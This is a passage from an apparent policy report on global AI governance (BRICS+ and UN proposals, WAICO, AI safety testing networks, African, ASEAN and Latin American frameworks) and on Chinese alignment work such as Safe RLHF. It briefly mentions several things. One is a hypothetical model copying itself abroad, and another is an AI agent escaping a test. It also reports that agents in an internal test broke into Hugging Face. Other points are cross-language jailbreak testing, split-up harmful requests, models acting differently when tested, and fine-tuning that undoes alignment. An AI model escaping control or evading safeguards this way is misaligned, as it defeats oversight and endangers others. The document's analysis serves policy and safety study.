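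Zeng and his colleagues argue that too many UN bodies each govern a piece of AI. UNESCO works on ethics, the International Telecommunication Union on technical standards and the Human Rights Council on privacy, with little coordination between them. They would first set up a mechanism to align these bodies' work. Later, the General Assembly could give a mandate to a global AI safety and governance platform, built on the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The platform would set standards and have some authority to oversee them. States would gradually accept binding duties through international conventions.

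The appendix lists over twenty mechanisms, each with an existing institution as a model. These are the ones that matter most for severe risks:

| Proposed mechanism | What it would do | Existing models |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of frontier models | Assess high-risk models and report dangers across borders | Nuclear inspections; the treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents |
| Common risk classification | Let countries grade AI risks in the same way | The international scale for nuclear events |
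| Emergency response | Suspend risky experiments, stop a model's deployment, freeze financial flows | The World Health Organization's emergency committee |
| Governance of critical resources | Coordinate the management of computing power, data, algorithms and chips | Trade, aviation and shipping rules |
| Compliance evaluation | Assess whether states keep their commitments, with a cost to their reputation if they don't | Trade policy reviews; nuclear compliance checks |

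Suppose a laboratory in California discovered that one of its models had copied itself to servers in other countries. The platform's designers hope that the US government would then notify other governments, experts would grade the incident on a shared scale, and states would quickly suspend similar experiments.

The precedents in the appendix also show how difficult this would be. The World Health Organization's emergency committee gives advice, and governments can ignore the recommendations that follow. Nuclear inspectors measure physical material at known sites, but an AI model's weights are files that people can copy and hide. The precedent for police cooperation is the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which China and Russia have not joined. A government that believed it was about to build the world's most powerful AI system might well accept some damage to its reputation.

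The plan also criticises some countries for using export controls to gain a strategic advantage, which makes cooperation harder. The Chinese government drafted its own export controls on AI eleven months later. No BRICS government seems to have formally adopted the plan. It is still useful because it describes, as the BRICS leaders never have, what UN-centred governance would involve if it included safety duties.

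### From a Chinese initiative to WAICO

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles, in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. China called for every country to have an equal right to develop AI, opposed technological monopolies and exclusive blocs, and wanted systems to stay under human control. It also supported discussing a new international institution for AI within the UN framework.

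The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. According to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025), it contains 13 proposals and is fairly detailed on safety. It recommends shared platforms for mutually recognised safety tests, a global framework for sharing threat information, and safety guidelines for open-source communities. It also supports the UN panel and dialogue. But the plan was published under the conference's name, not the central government's, and no ministry publicly took responsibility for carrying it out.

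At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, tentatively based in Shanghai. Its goals were to deepen cooperation on innovation, narrow the gap in access to AI and coordinate governance. Xi took up the idea at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea in November. By June 2026 China was stepping up its preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July.

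China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is not a UN agency, although in 2023 China talked about an institution within the UN framework. A plausible reason for the change is speed, since China could found WAICO with any governments willing to sign, while a new UN agency would need the support of many that don't want one.

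UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His remark suggests that he doesn't see WAICO as a threat to the UN's own bodies, though he may have chosen not to voice such a concern. Xinhua's claim that WAICO is the first such organisation is true only if we count just bodies with a founding treaty. The Global Partnership on AI, a looser group that includes India and Brazil, has existed since 2020.

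### Which BRICS+ countries signed

RIA Novosti's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026) lists all 29 original signatories. The list matches Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026), which counts ten African and twelve Asian countries. Eight more countries (Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam) signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

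| Group | Signed 16 July | Signed 31 July | Not among the 37 known signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRICS members | Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa | Iran | Egypt, India, UAE |
| Invited to BRICS | none | none | Saudi Arabia |
| BRICS partners | Belarus, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Uzbekistan | Vietnam | Bolivia, Nigeria, Thailand, Uganda |

The Chinese government counts 38 founding members, so these lists are missing one, which could be a country in the last column. Thailand's absence is a little surprising because its prime minister spoke at the conference the day after the signing. No G7 country is on either list.

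India's absence is easier to understand. It joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for minerals, chips and AI infrastructure, in February 2026, a month after the UAE. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* describes WAICO as a counterweight to that initiative. India and the UAE both want American chips, and India also has a long-standing rivalry with China. But Pax Silica doesn't explain the absence of Egypt, which has good relations with Beijing and may not have decided yet whether to join WAICO.

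WAICO therefore can't speak for BRICS, although seven of the ten members have signed.

### What WAICO can do, and whether it legally exists

The official summaries of the agreement describe WAICO's aims more than its powers. WAICO is supposed to promote cooperation and keep AI development "beneficial, safe and fair". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from RCC, a body of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems interoperable and supporting open-source development. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) adds that WAICO will help members align national strategies, run joint research and education projects, and introduce AI in industry and medicine.

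None of these accounts mentions a power to inspect laboratories, test models or penalise members. They also don't describe WAICO's decision-making organs, budget or voting rules. The voting rules are particularly important because they would affect how much influence China has. If each member has one vote, Ethiopia and Lesotho together could outvote China on a technical standard. If decisions need consensus, every member, including China, would have a veto.

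The summaries of WAICO's functions also omit shared safety tests and threat reporting, perhaps the most useful ideas in the 2025 Action Plan. WAICO could still adopt them under its general aim of safety, but its founders have so far presented it mainly as a development organisation.

A country that signs a treaty of this kind usually isn't bound by it until it ratifies or formally accepts it. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to ratify it and was still working to set up the organisation, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). Russia's prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, then signed a decree accepting the agreement and told the foreign ministry to notify China, according to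 Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026).

It is unclear whether the agreement is in force. Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the date it takes effect, but gives the same date for the Russian decree, so the site may have confused the two. China and Russia are the only countries whose approval is easy to confirm, and most treaties with dozens of signatories need more than two approvals to take effect. Even if the agreement is in force, the organisation may lack the staff to do its work.

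### Does WAICO offer access or create dependence?

Critics worry that WAICO will tie developing countries to Chinese technology. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium, writing for DigiChina, calls it a way to push the Global South onto China's AI "stack" of chips, cloud services, models and applications. The worry is reasonable, because once a government has trained its staff on one company's tools and stored its data in that company's cloud, switching to a competitor is expensive. Common standards could make switching even more expensive if they fit Chinese products best.

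WAICO's supporters reply that developing countries need access to AI and that American companies and the US government don't reliably provide it. A recent example is the US restrictions of June 2026 on Anthropic's models, which covered both Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Financial Express. Johanna Costigan, also writing in DigiChina, thinks China's offer to protect countries from exclusion probably persuades those without a frontier laboratory, which is almost all of them.

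Xi's offers at the July conference are the best evidence of what developing countries would get, at least at first. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he promised 5,000 places in training courses and seminars over five years, AI application centres with BRICS and five regional groups, and an AI-based weather warning system for 30 countries. If the training places were divided evenly among the roughly 130 countries in the main UN grouping of developing states, each country would get seven or eight a year. That could help a small regulator, but it is too little to create dependence or close the skills gap.

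These are also China's own promises, not WAICO's, and Xi didn't make them conditional on joining. India could benefit from a BRICS centre without signing anything. Anyone with an internet connection can get Chinese companies' open-weight models, which are the most valuable thing those companies offer. So WAICO doesn't seem to provide access that nobody else does, at least for now. Its main attraction may be a say in standards for governments that had no vote on the G7's texts.

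How a country uses AI affects its dependence on suppliers more than whether it joins WAICO. If Zambia's health ministry downloads a Chinese open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, the developer can't take the model away, although the ministry still needs chips and engineers. If the ministry rents the same model through a Chinese cloud service, it stays dependent on the supplier. China's draft export controls would require licences for frontier models' weights but not for online services, which would push customers towards renting.

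Some signatories are also spreading their risks. Indonesia, for example, works with both American and Chinese cloud companies. Schaefer considers the offer more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts to found technology bodies, but she wants to see a broader range of countries join before she believes it is gaining support. Nine more countries have joined since the original signing, but the eight that the Chinese government has named include no major AI power or G7 member.

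WAICO has hardly begun to operate, so the argument that it makes other members dependent on China is stronger as a prediction than as an account of what has happened so far. The argument would be much more convincing if WAICO adopted Chinese standards without serious input from other members, or if its projects used only Chinese suppliers.

### India's summit and the testing network

India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 ended with the *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed it, including the United States, Britain and China. This was a diplomatic success for India, since the United States and Britain had refused to sign the previous summit's statement in Paris. BRICS leaders adopted a separate declaration in New Delhi in September 2026.

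The declaration is voluntary and covers seven themes, including safe and trusted AI, skills, social inclusion, science, energy efficiency and wider access to AI resources. The signatories took note of several projects, including a charter on spreading AI more widely and the "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for making systems secure and reliable.

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union concentrated on the dangers of frontier models. An official there might have asked whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent. In New Delhi, officials were more likely to ask whether a farmer could use the model in Marathi and how much it would cost. Both questions are legitimate, and the second affects far more people at present. But with this change in emphasis, the summits focused less on loss of control just as models were becoming more capable of causing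 it.

The declaration also drew so many signatures partly because it requires so little. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, said that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still sign because the declaration creates no authority over anyone.

The summits' most practical result for safety is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments agreed to form at the Seoul summit in May 2024. It first met in San Francisco that November. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

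Its members test models together. For example, they have tried out shared methods for testing agents, and they have given models the same kinds of harmful request in several languages to compare how well the safeguards held up. These comparisons can reveal whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English will answer it in Swahili. The UN panel doesn't do this kind of testing, and nothing in the official accounts of WAICO suggests that WAICO will.

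No BRICS country was among the network's founders, though China and India now have bodies that they present as safety institutes. The World Internet Conference report similarly complains that few countries take part in joint assessments of frontier risks, and that standards and procedures are confined to those countries. The complaint is fair, because the methods that testers settle on now may become the standards other countries have to meet later.

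There is also good reason to be cautious about adding China. Useful tests reveal exactly how to get around a model's safeguards, and governments that see each other as military rivals won't want to share that information. They could start with less sensitive work, such as agreeing on how to measure whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test, without sharing successful attacks.

### The US–China dialogue

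The United States and China have the most advanced AI companies, so an agreement between them could affect frontier models more quickly than action by the UN or WAICO. Official talks on AI between the two governments in Geneva in May 2024 produced no joint statement. That November, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In July 2026, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group wrote in DigiChina that a new bilateral dialogue was still taking shape, and that safety might be one of the few areas where the two countries' interests were beginning to overlap.

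On 25 September, after President Donald Trump and Xi met that month, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The Chinese name is broader and could cover chip controls as well as AI systems far more capable than people.

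An incident channel could be useful even if the US and Chinese governments agree on little else. If an AI agent escaped from a test at an American company and attacked a Chinese hospital's network, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack by the US government. Through the channel, the US government could quickly explain what had happened and how to block the agent. This would work only if the company noticed the escape and reported it promptly, and if the Chinese officials believed the explanation.

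The next exchange was due by November, but there seems to be no public record of a formal session by early December 2026. The blog post *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026) reports secondhand that US Secretary of State Marco Rubio described technical-level conversations with China as a work in progress, which fits the lack of any announced result.

The other BRICS governments have reason to welcome the talks, because an accident or an arms race between the two countries would affect them as well. But only the United States and China take part, and Guterres said at the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries". If the two discussed a dangerous model there that companies in São Paulo or Bengaluru were also running, regulators in Brazil and India would learn about it only if the American or Chinese government chose to tell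 them.

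## What do researchers and regional bodies in Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia propose?

Most proposals from these regions are about testing and governing AI that companies elsewhere build. The most detailed one on safety comes from Africa. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) describes the risks AI poses on the continent and sets out a five-step plan for dealing with them.

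### Risks in the African safety agenda

Segun and colleagues sort the risks, without ranking them, into the categories of the 2025 International AI Safety Report: malicious use, malfunction and effects on society as a whole. Most of these risks exist everywhere, but the team argues that fragile institutions and dependence on foreign suppliers make them worse in Africa.

For example, a self-described youth organisation used ChatGPT to produce comments and articles to influence Ghana's presidential election, and OpenAI banned its accounts. In Uganda, police said facial recognition had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists fear the government will use the technology against critics.

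AI systems also tend to work less well in African languages and settings. During the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, Meta's moderation system sometimes failed to flag hate speech and violent content.

African economies are also vulnerable to automation-first adoption, in which employers use AI mainly to replace workers rather than to help them do more. Kenya has almost two million digital workers, according to an industry association that Segun and colleagues cite, and outsourcing contributes about $200 million to Ghana's economy. If a British bank replaced a call centre in Accra with a chatbot, the bank would keep the savings, while Ghana would lose the wages and have to pay for any retraining.

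They also cover environmental harm. Old electronics already end up at dumps such as Agbogbloshie in Accra, and demand for new AI hardware could add to this waste. Only 11 African countries have a national law or policy on electronic waste.

Under a heading that includes "loss of control", the agenda discusses armed drones, mercenaries and insurgents who might seize AI-enabled weapons. These are serious dangers in the Sahel, but they are different from a model that resists correction by its developer. Some other examples barely involve AI, such as the Nigerian government's request for access to Twitter so that it could delete posts. The agenda is therefore stronger on misuse and unequal harm than on alignment.

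### Few safety measures, and a plan for more

The Global Index on Responsible AI, a survey of 138 countries, assessed 41 African countries for government frameworks, government actions and work by non-state groups on the safety, accuracy and reliability of AI. It found at least one of these in only 11 of the 41 countries (26.8%), and all three only in Kenya.

The definition of a government framework was broad enough to include a passage in Kenya's digital masterplan about the need for a future AI strategy. But the data end in November 2023, before the African Union adopted its strategy, so the current figure is probably higher. Many countries also have existing laws to build on, as 36 of the continent's 54 have data protection laws and 39 have laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime.

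The plan has five steps:

- **Human rights**: governments would base AI rules on human rights, with legal safeguards for the people most exposed to harm and a say for affected communities.
- **An African AI safety institute**: it would test locally developed models, study risks in the region and seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models.
- **Public education**: schools, universities and civic groups would teach people how AI works and how to recognise generated content.
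- **Early warning**: a monitoring system would look for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation on social media, messaging services and radio. Researchers would build benchmarks in at least 25 African languages to check how well it works.
- **A yearly African Union forum**: it would have an initial mandate of at least ten years, publish an annual report on risks and incidents, and negotiate with technology companies on behalf of African countries.

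Segun and colleagues give no costs and name no funder, so it is hard to judge how much of this is feasible. The language benchmarks seem the easiest place to start, because researchers could build them one language at a time and any developer could use them.

The early warning system is riskier. It would help peacebuilders respond to a false rumour in Oromo before it led to violence, but its warnings would also go to the authorities, some of whom the team suspects of using surveillance against opponents. An independent operator and strict limits on access to private messages would reduce this danger, but the plan does not discuss either.

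### ILINA and the EU's code of practice

Cecil Abungu, a co-author of the agenda, founded the ILINA Program, a Kenyan research and training programme on AI safety. Its researchers are more concerned with highly capable models than most of the regional bodies are. Abungu, Marie Victoire Iradukunda and others made the general argument for this concern in a 2024 paper, *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*.

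Iradukunda has also argued that developing countries can benefit from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. As Schwab and colleagues summarise her reasoning, the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and customising a model for each market is expensive, so companies that sign it will tend to apply those measures worldwide. If the code leads a developer to train a model not to help with biological weapons, users in Nairobi will probably get the same model as users in Paris.

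Others in the same literature argue that companies can easily divide AI compliance by market, selling an identical model everywhere but giving European customers far more documentation than anyone else. Both views may be right about different duties. Refusals that a company trains into a model apply wherever the model is sold, but risk assessments and incident reports go only to the authorities entitled to them. Companies can also turn on external safeguards, such as filters on a chatbot's answers, in some countries and not others.

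The code is therefore a useful minimum for countries without much testing capacity, but its value depends on which developers sign it. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and no Chinese developer was among the original signatories. A government that relies on the code also has no vote on changes to it, a dependence on outside rules that many African researchers want to reduce.

### The African Union's strategy and ASEAN's guide

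The 55-member African Union adopted its Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes it as non-binding guidance that could become the basis for a binding regional instrument. The African Union classifies risks as environmental, system-level (such as bias), structural (such as unemployment) or threats to African values, whereas the EU grades uses of AI by how dangerous they are. Governments can use the African categories to identify kinds of harm, but not to decide which systems need the strictest checks.

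Safety standards are one of the 15 areas for action in the African Union's AI strategy. Governments are to develop flexible rules for the safety and security challenges of advanced AI. The African Union also wants an annual conference on AI safety and a group of experts on AI's effects on peace and security, and it has since appointed an advisory group on those effects. Segun and colleagues welcome the strategy but find little emphasis on technical safety measures, citing a critique that G. Chege wrote for ILINA in 2024. For example, the strategy acknowledges disinformation as a risk but has little on systems for detecting it.

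The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published its voluntary *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in February 2024, mainly for organisations that develop or use AI rather than for governments. The guide recommends that an organisation set up internal oversight, assess the risk of each system, and decide how closely people need to supervise it based on how likely and severe any harm would be. For example, a shop could let software recommend shoes without supervision, but a doctor should probably review an AI diagnosis. ASEAN asks governments mostly to train workers, fund research and help companies adopt good practices.

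ASEAN's officials warn in the guide that AI systems' speed and decision-making are "quickly outpacing monitoring and validation tools". Alignment researchers have a similar central worry, but the guide was written for traditional AI in commercial use. ASEAN added guidance on generative AI in 2025. It also has a Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025 to 2030, according to Fulcrum, a Singaporean site on South-East Asian affairs, and is developing an AI Safety Network. The network could become more important for severe risks than these documents if its members test models together.

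### Latin America

Ministers and senior officials from about twenty Latin American and Caribbean countries adopted the Santiago Declaration in October 2023, at a meeting that Chile organised with UNESCO. They supported principles such as safety, fairness, privacy and human oversight, and agreed to work towards a regional council on AI. The declaration is a political text with no enforcement mechanism, much like the BRICS leaders' later statement.

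Latin America's best-known model project is Latam-GPT, an open language model led by Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence and launched in February 2026. Its developers adapted Meta's Llama model using data from across the region, with a budget of about $550,000. They wanted it to reflect the region's history, culture and ways of speaking. This could make answers more accurate and less stereotyped, which is a safety benefit in the broad sense, but the project was not designed to study deception or loss of control.

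A few small groups work on those problems. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub trains students in technical safety, and the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, a Spanish-speaking policy group, has written advice for governments on AI and other catastrophic risks. This work is cheap compared with experiments on advanced models, so it is a sensible place for small groups to start.

Latin American governments have been more involved than African ones in writing binding international rules. According to Schwab and colleagues, five of the eleven non-member states that negotiated the Council of Europe's AI treaty were Latin American and none were African.

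### Does a study of 327 documents show a "third path"?

In *Pragmatic pluralism*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) of the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge argue that regional bodies are building AI governance around shared practical problems, rather than choosing between the United States and China or copying the EU. The school calls this a strategic "third path".

The study covers 327 documents from 2015 to 2024, all from the official websites of four bodies: 72 from Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), 85 from ASEAN, 99 from the African Union and 71 from the G20. The documents include strategies, ministerial declarations, press releases and speeches. The researchers used a language model to help with the initial coding by theme, then checked quotations by hand, developed the final themes and mapped which bodies shared them. They counted a theme as a priority for a body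 if it appeared at least eight times.

All four bodies shared ten themes, including digital transformation, education, gender equality, work and climate policy, but safety was not among them. Only the African Union and the G20 had "AI risks" among their fifteen most frequent themes. The African Union's documents mentioned AI risks 19 times and digital transformation 66 times.

Turobov and colleagues found that the bodies often pursue the same goal by different means. To reduce bias, for instance, APEC promotes regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test a system under supervision, while the G20 asks for more varied training data. The researchers call such methods "functionally equivalent" and conclude that countries can cooperate without adopting identical laws.

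The documents are good evidence that these bodies have similar priorities, but they are statements of intention, so they can't show that different methods produce the same results. To test this, researchers would have to compare outcomes, such as whether a credit-scoring system treated women more fairly after a sandbox trial than after a change to its training data.

The study also applies the idea of equivalence too loosely to data policy. APEC and the G20 want data to move freely across borders, while the African Union and ASEAN put more emphasis on local control. Turobov and colleagues call these approaches functionally equivalent because each body's approach solves a problem its members face, but almost any two policies would meet that standard.

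The choice of bodies further weakens the "third path" conclusion. APEC includes the United States, China, Japan and Australia, and the G20 includes every G7 country. The researchers say their "global majority" represents 62% of the world's economy, but that is APEC's share, as the school's earlier article on APEC, *Beyond western paradigms* (2025), shows. The two largest economies in that figure are the United States and China, and the third path is supposed to avoid choosing between them. The researchers also list Brazil and Argentina among APEC's Latin American economies, though neither is a member.

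A July 2026 Bennett School of Public Policy article from the project covered 1,041 documents from a larger set of bodies, including NATO and the OECD, and again emphasised shared priorities. If Western-led bodies have much the same priorities, shared priorities are not evidence of a separate path.

The study does support the more modest conclusion that ASEAN's members are not committing themselves to either the United States or China on AI governance. In 2024, for example, ASEAN agreed to work with the United States on compatible AI rules and also "noted" China's governance initiative.

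Turobov and colleagues also respond to the objection that regional frameworks lack enforcement. They argue that a country without trained staff can't carry out complex safety checks however strict its law is, so the rules have to include training. This is a good reply, but training doesn't replace enforcement when a company knows how to comply and chooses not to.

### Shortages of computing power and money

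Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers and about 2% of its data centres, according to figures that Segun and colleagues cite. Only 37% of Africans use the internet, compared with 67% worldwide. Okolo and Raji also cite a forecast that training a leading model would cost $1 billion by 2027, nearly 2,000 times the budget of Latam-GPT. Many researchers who could do the work move to richer countries.

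Foreign companies are supplying part of the missing computing power. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced $1 billion of digital investment in Kenya in 2024, and Huawei has planned to spend $430 million on African data centres. But a safety institute that rented computing power from a developer might find it awkward to criticise that developer's models. Speakers in discussions summarised in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) called for public regional computing centres, which would give testers more independence.

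Safety testing costs far less than training a frontier model. A small team in Kampala could use an ordinary online service to check a chatbot's safeguards in Luganda, much as the international network of safety institutes has done in other languages. Computing power is a bigger obstacle for researchers who want to run thousands of automated tests or study the internal workings of a large open-weight model.

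### Can countries without frontier laboratories influence developers?

Supporters of a larger role for these countries say that they have several kinds of leverage:

- **Market access**: a government can block a product until the company fixes it. ASEAN has about 670 million people, so its members would have more influence if they acted together. Speakers at a session that Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* summarises also favoured pooling resources.
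- **Procurement**: a health ministry can refuse to buy a chatbot that has not passed safety tests in local languages.
- **Convening power**: the South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) presents India's AI summit as proof that a developing country can put its concerns at the centre of the global agenda. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, believes that technologically capable middle powers can also mediate between the United States and China.
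- **Local testing**: researchers who speak Yoruba or Quechua can find failures that a laboratory in California would miss.

The policy analyst Anton Leicht is sceptical. According to Schwab and colleagues, he argues that even the EU has repeatedly delayed its AI Act and would find it politically difficult to enforce against frontier developers. He also argues that international agreements can't bind a US government that treats control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity. He thinks countries without frontier developers should concentrate on how people use AI within their borders.

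The rules these countries have written so far partly support him. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, bans address the uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as their capabilities. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models have the power to act on their findings. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample, but regulators can't enforce them while they are still drafts.

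In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, because people were using it to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. xAI restricted the feature within days, and both governments later restored access. Regulators in Britain and California were also investigating xAI at the time, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to losing access to the two markets.

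The harm in that case was also visible, and the company could fix it by restricting one feature. Governments would find it much harder to use a block to influence how a laboratory trains its next model or what it does with a dangerous unreleased one. For example, banning a public chatbot in Jakarta or Nairobi would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were part of an internal test. Leicht therefore seems right about frontier development, while his critics are right that these countries can do a good deal about the products their citizens use.

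## What technical alignment methods have Chinese laboratories proposed?

Chinese laboratories can test alignment proposals by retraining large models, which few groups in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia can afford to do. Peking University retrained models to test Safe RLHF, which adds a separate limit on harm to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Shanghai AI Laboratory did so to produce SafeWork-R1. By contrast, Zeng Yi's "super co-alignment" concerns AI systems that don't exist yet and rests mostly on argument.

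### How ordinary RLHF scores an answer

The three steps of ordinary RLHF are collecting people's choices between pairs of answers, training a reward model to predict those choices, and training the language model to score highly with it. The reward model gives each answer a score, R. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns a difference in scores into a probability:

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

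If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the difference is 1, and the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time.

It is hard to capture everything people want in one score. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed, well-organised answer is more helpful in the narrow sense that it does what the user asked, while a refusal that mentions the legal risks is less harmful. If annotators can only give one overall preference, some will prefer the detailed answer and others the refusal, and the reward model will learn a muddled average of the two.

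### Safe RLHF: a separate limit on harm

The Peking University team asked annotators to check each answer against 14 categories of harm and label it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. The annotators then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings in the usual way. A second model, the cost model, learns from the harmlessness rankings and safety labels to give more harmful answers higher scores. The labels train it to score harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below zero.

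In a hypothetical example, answer A to a question has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, while answer B has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1. Answer A is slightly more helpful, but the cost model classifies it as harmful and answer B as harmless.

Ideally, the language model would earn as much reward as possible without ever writing an answer with a cost above zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible answer, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead:

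maximise J_R(θ) subject to J_C(θ) ≤ 0

Here θ stands for the language model's parameters, J_R is the average reward, and J_C is the average cost plus a safety margin, d, that the developer chooses. They then used a Lagrangian, a standard way to turn a problem with a limit into one without:

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0 of [−J_R(θ) + λ · J_C(θ)]

The multiplier λ sets how heavily training penalizes harm. In effect, training scores each answer as its reward minus λ times its cost, so answer A scores 3 − 2λ and answer B scores 2 + λ. If λ is zero, A scores higher, 3 to 2. The two are equal when λ is 1/3, and B scores higher at any larger value. When λ is 1, for example, B scores 3 and A scores 1.

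Training adjusts λ, so the developer doesn't have to guess the right value. It rises while the average cost is over the limit, which penalizes harmful answers more heavily. Once the model is within the limit, λ can fall, and training puts more weight on helpfulness again.

A limit on the average cost can still allow harmful answers. With no safety margin, a model could give the harmful answer A a third of the time and B the rest of the time, because its average cost would be exactly zero. A margin of 1 would rule out A completely, but a developer can't calculate the right margin this easily for a real model, which answers thousands of kinds of question.

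### What the Peking University team found

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small model that often gave harmful answers, and ran the process three times. From the second round, researchers also tried to provoke harmful answers and added the questions that succeeded to the training set. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca's answers to the test questions harmful, compared with 2.45% for the final model, Beaver-v3.

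People also found Beaver-v3 more helpful, so it did not achieve this by refusing to answer everything. Its helpfulness rose by about 364 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, and its harmlessness rose by about 238. On the usual version of that scale, a 364-point lead means winning about 89% of comparisons.

The team also tried a simpler method, fixing the weight on harm in advance, with seven values from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved results on one aim but worsened them on the other, and even moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than Safe RLHF. GPT-4 rather than people judged this comparison, though its verdicts mostly agreed with human ones elsewhere in the study.

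Annotators were somewhat more consistent when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

In the second and third rounds, the cost model matched people's safety labels on only about 85% of test answers, and Safe RLHF can limit only the harm that the cost model recognises. The experiments also covered only single questions and answers, so they did not test what happens when a user spreads a dangerous request over several innocent-looking messages.

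### Later work on Safe RLHF

Other researchers have tried to give the method mathematical guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) builds on Safe RLHF but criticises it for offering no formal guarantee that a trained model will respect the limit. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents two algorithms that provably converge on the best solution, work for conversations of any length and don't need a reward model.

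Some of these algorithms learn how to improve a model by trying slightly altered versions of it and asking people for feedback, but an altered version might itself be harmful. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (November 2026) proposes a method that, with high probability, keeps every version run during training within the limits. This would matter most for an agent that acts in the real world while it learns. However, no such proof can correct for feedback from people who failed to notice a harm.

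The Peking University group has since studied other kinds of models and failures. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends Safe RLHF to questions that combine text and images, and reports a better balance of helpfulness and safety than other methods. *AI Deception* (2025) studies AI systems that mislead people, which is a harder problem than harmful answers because a deceptive system may look safe to an annotator. Yaodong Yang, a co-author of Safe RLHF, worked on it with a large team that included Zeng Yi, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and researchers from Oxford and Concordia AI.

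*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), by Jiaming Ji, Yaodong Yang and others, reports the group's most troubling result for its own method. They treated a language model as a tool for compressing text, since text that a model predicts well takes less space to store. Further training changed a model's ability to compress a dataset more if the dataset was small. Alignment data is tiny compared with pre-training data, the text a model first learns from, so the model tends to lose its alignment first and drift back towards its earlier behaviour. This effect, which they call "elasticity", was stronger in larger models and in models with more pre-training data.

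The researchers lacked the resources to check the effect throughout training, and their theory depends on an assumption about how the data is distributed. If the finding holds generally, though, it is a serious problem for open-weight models. A developer might reduce harmful answers to 2% before release, and a user could undo much of that reduction with a little extra training, perhaps without meaning to.

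### Four aims for alignment

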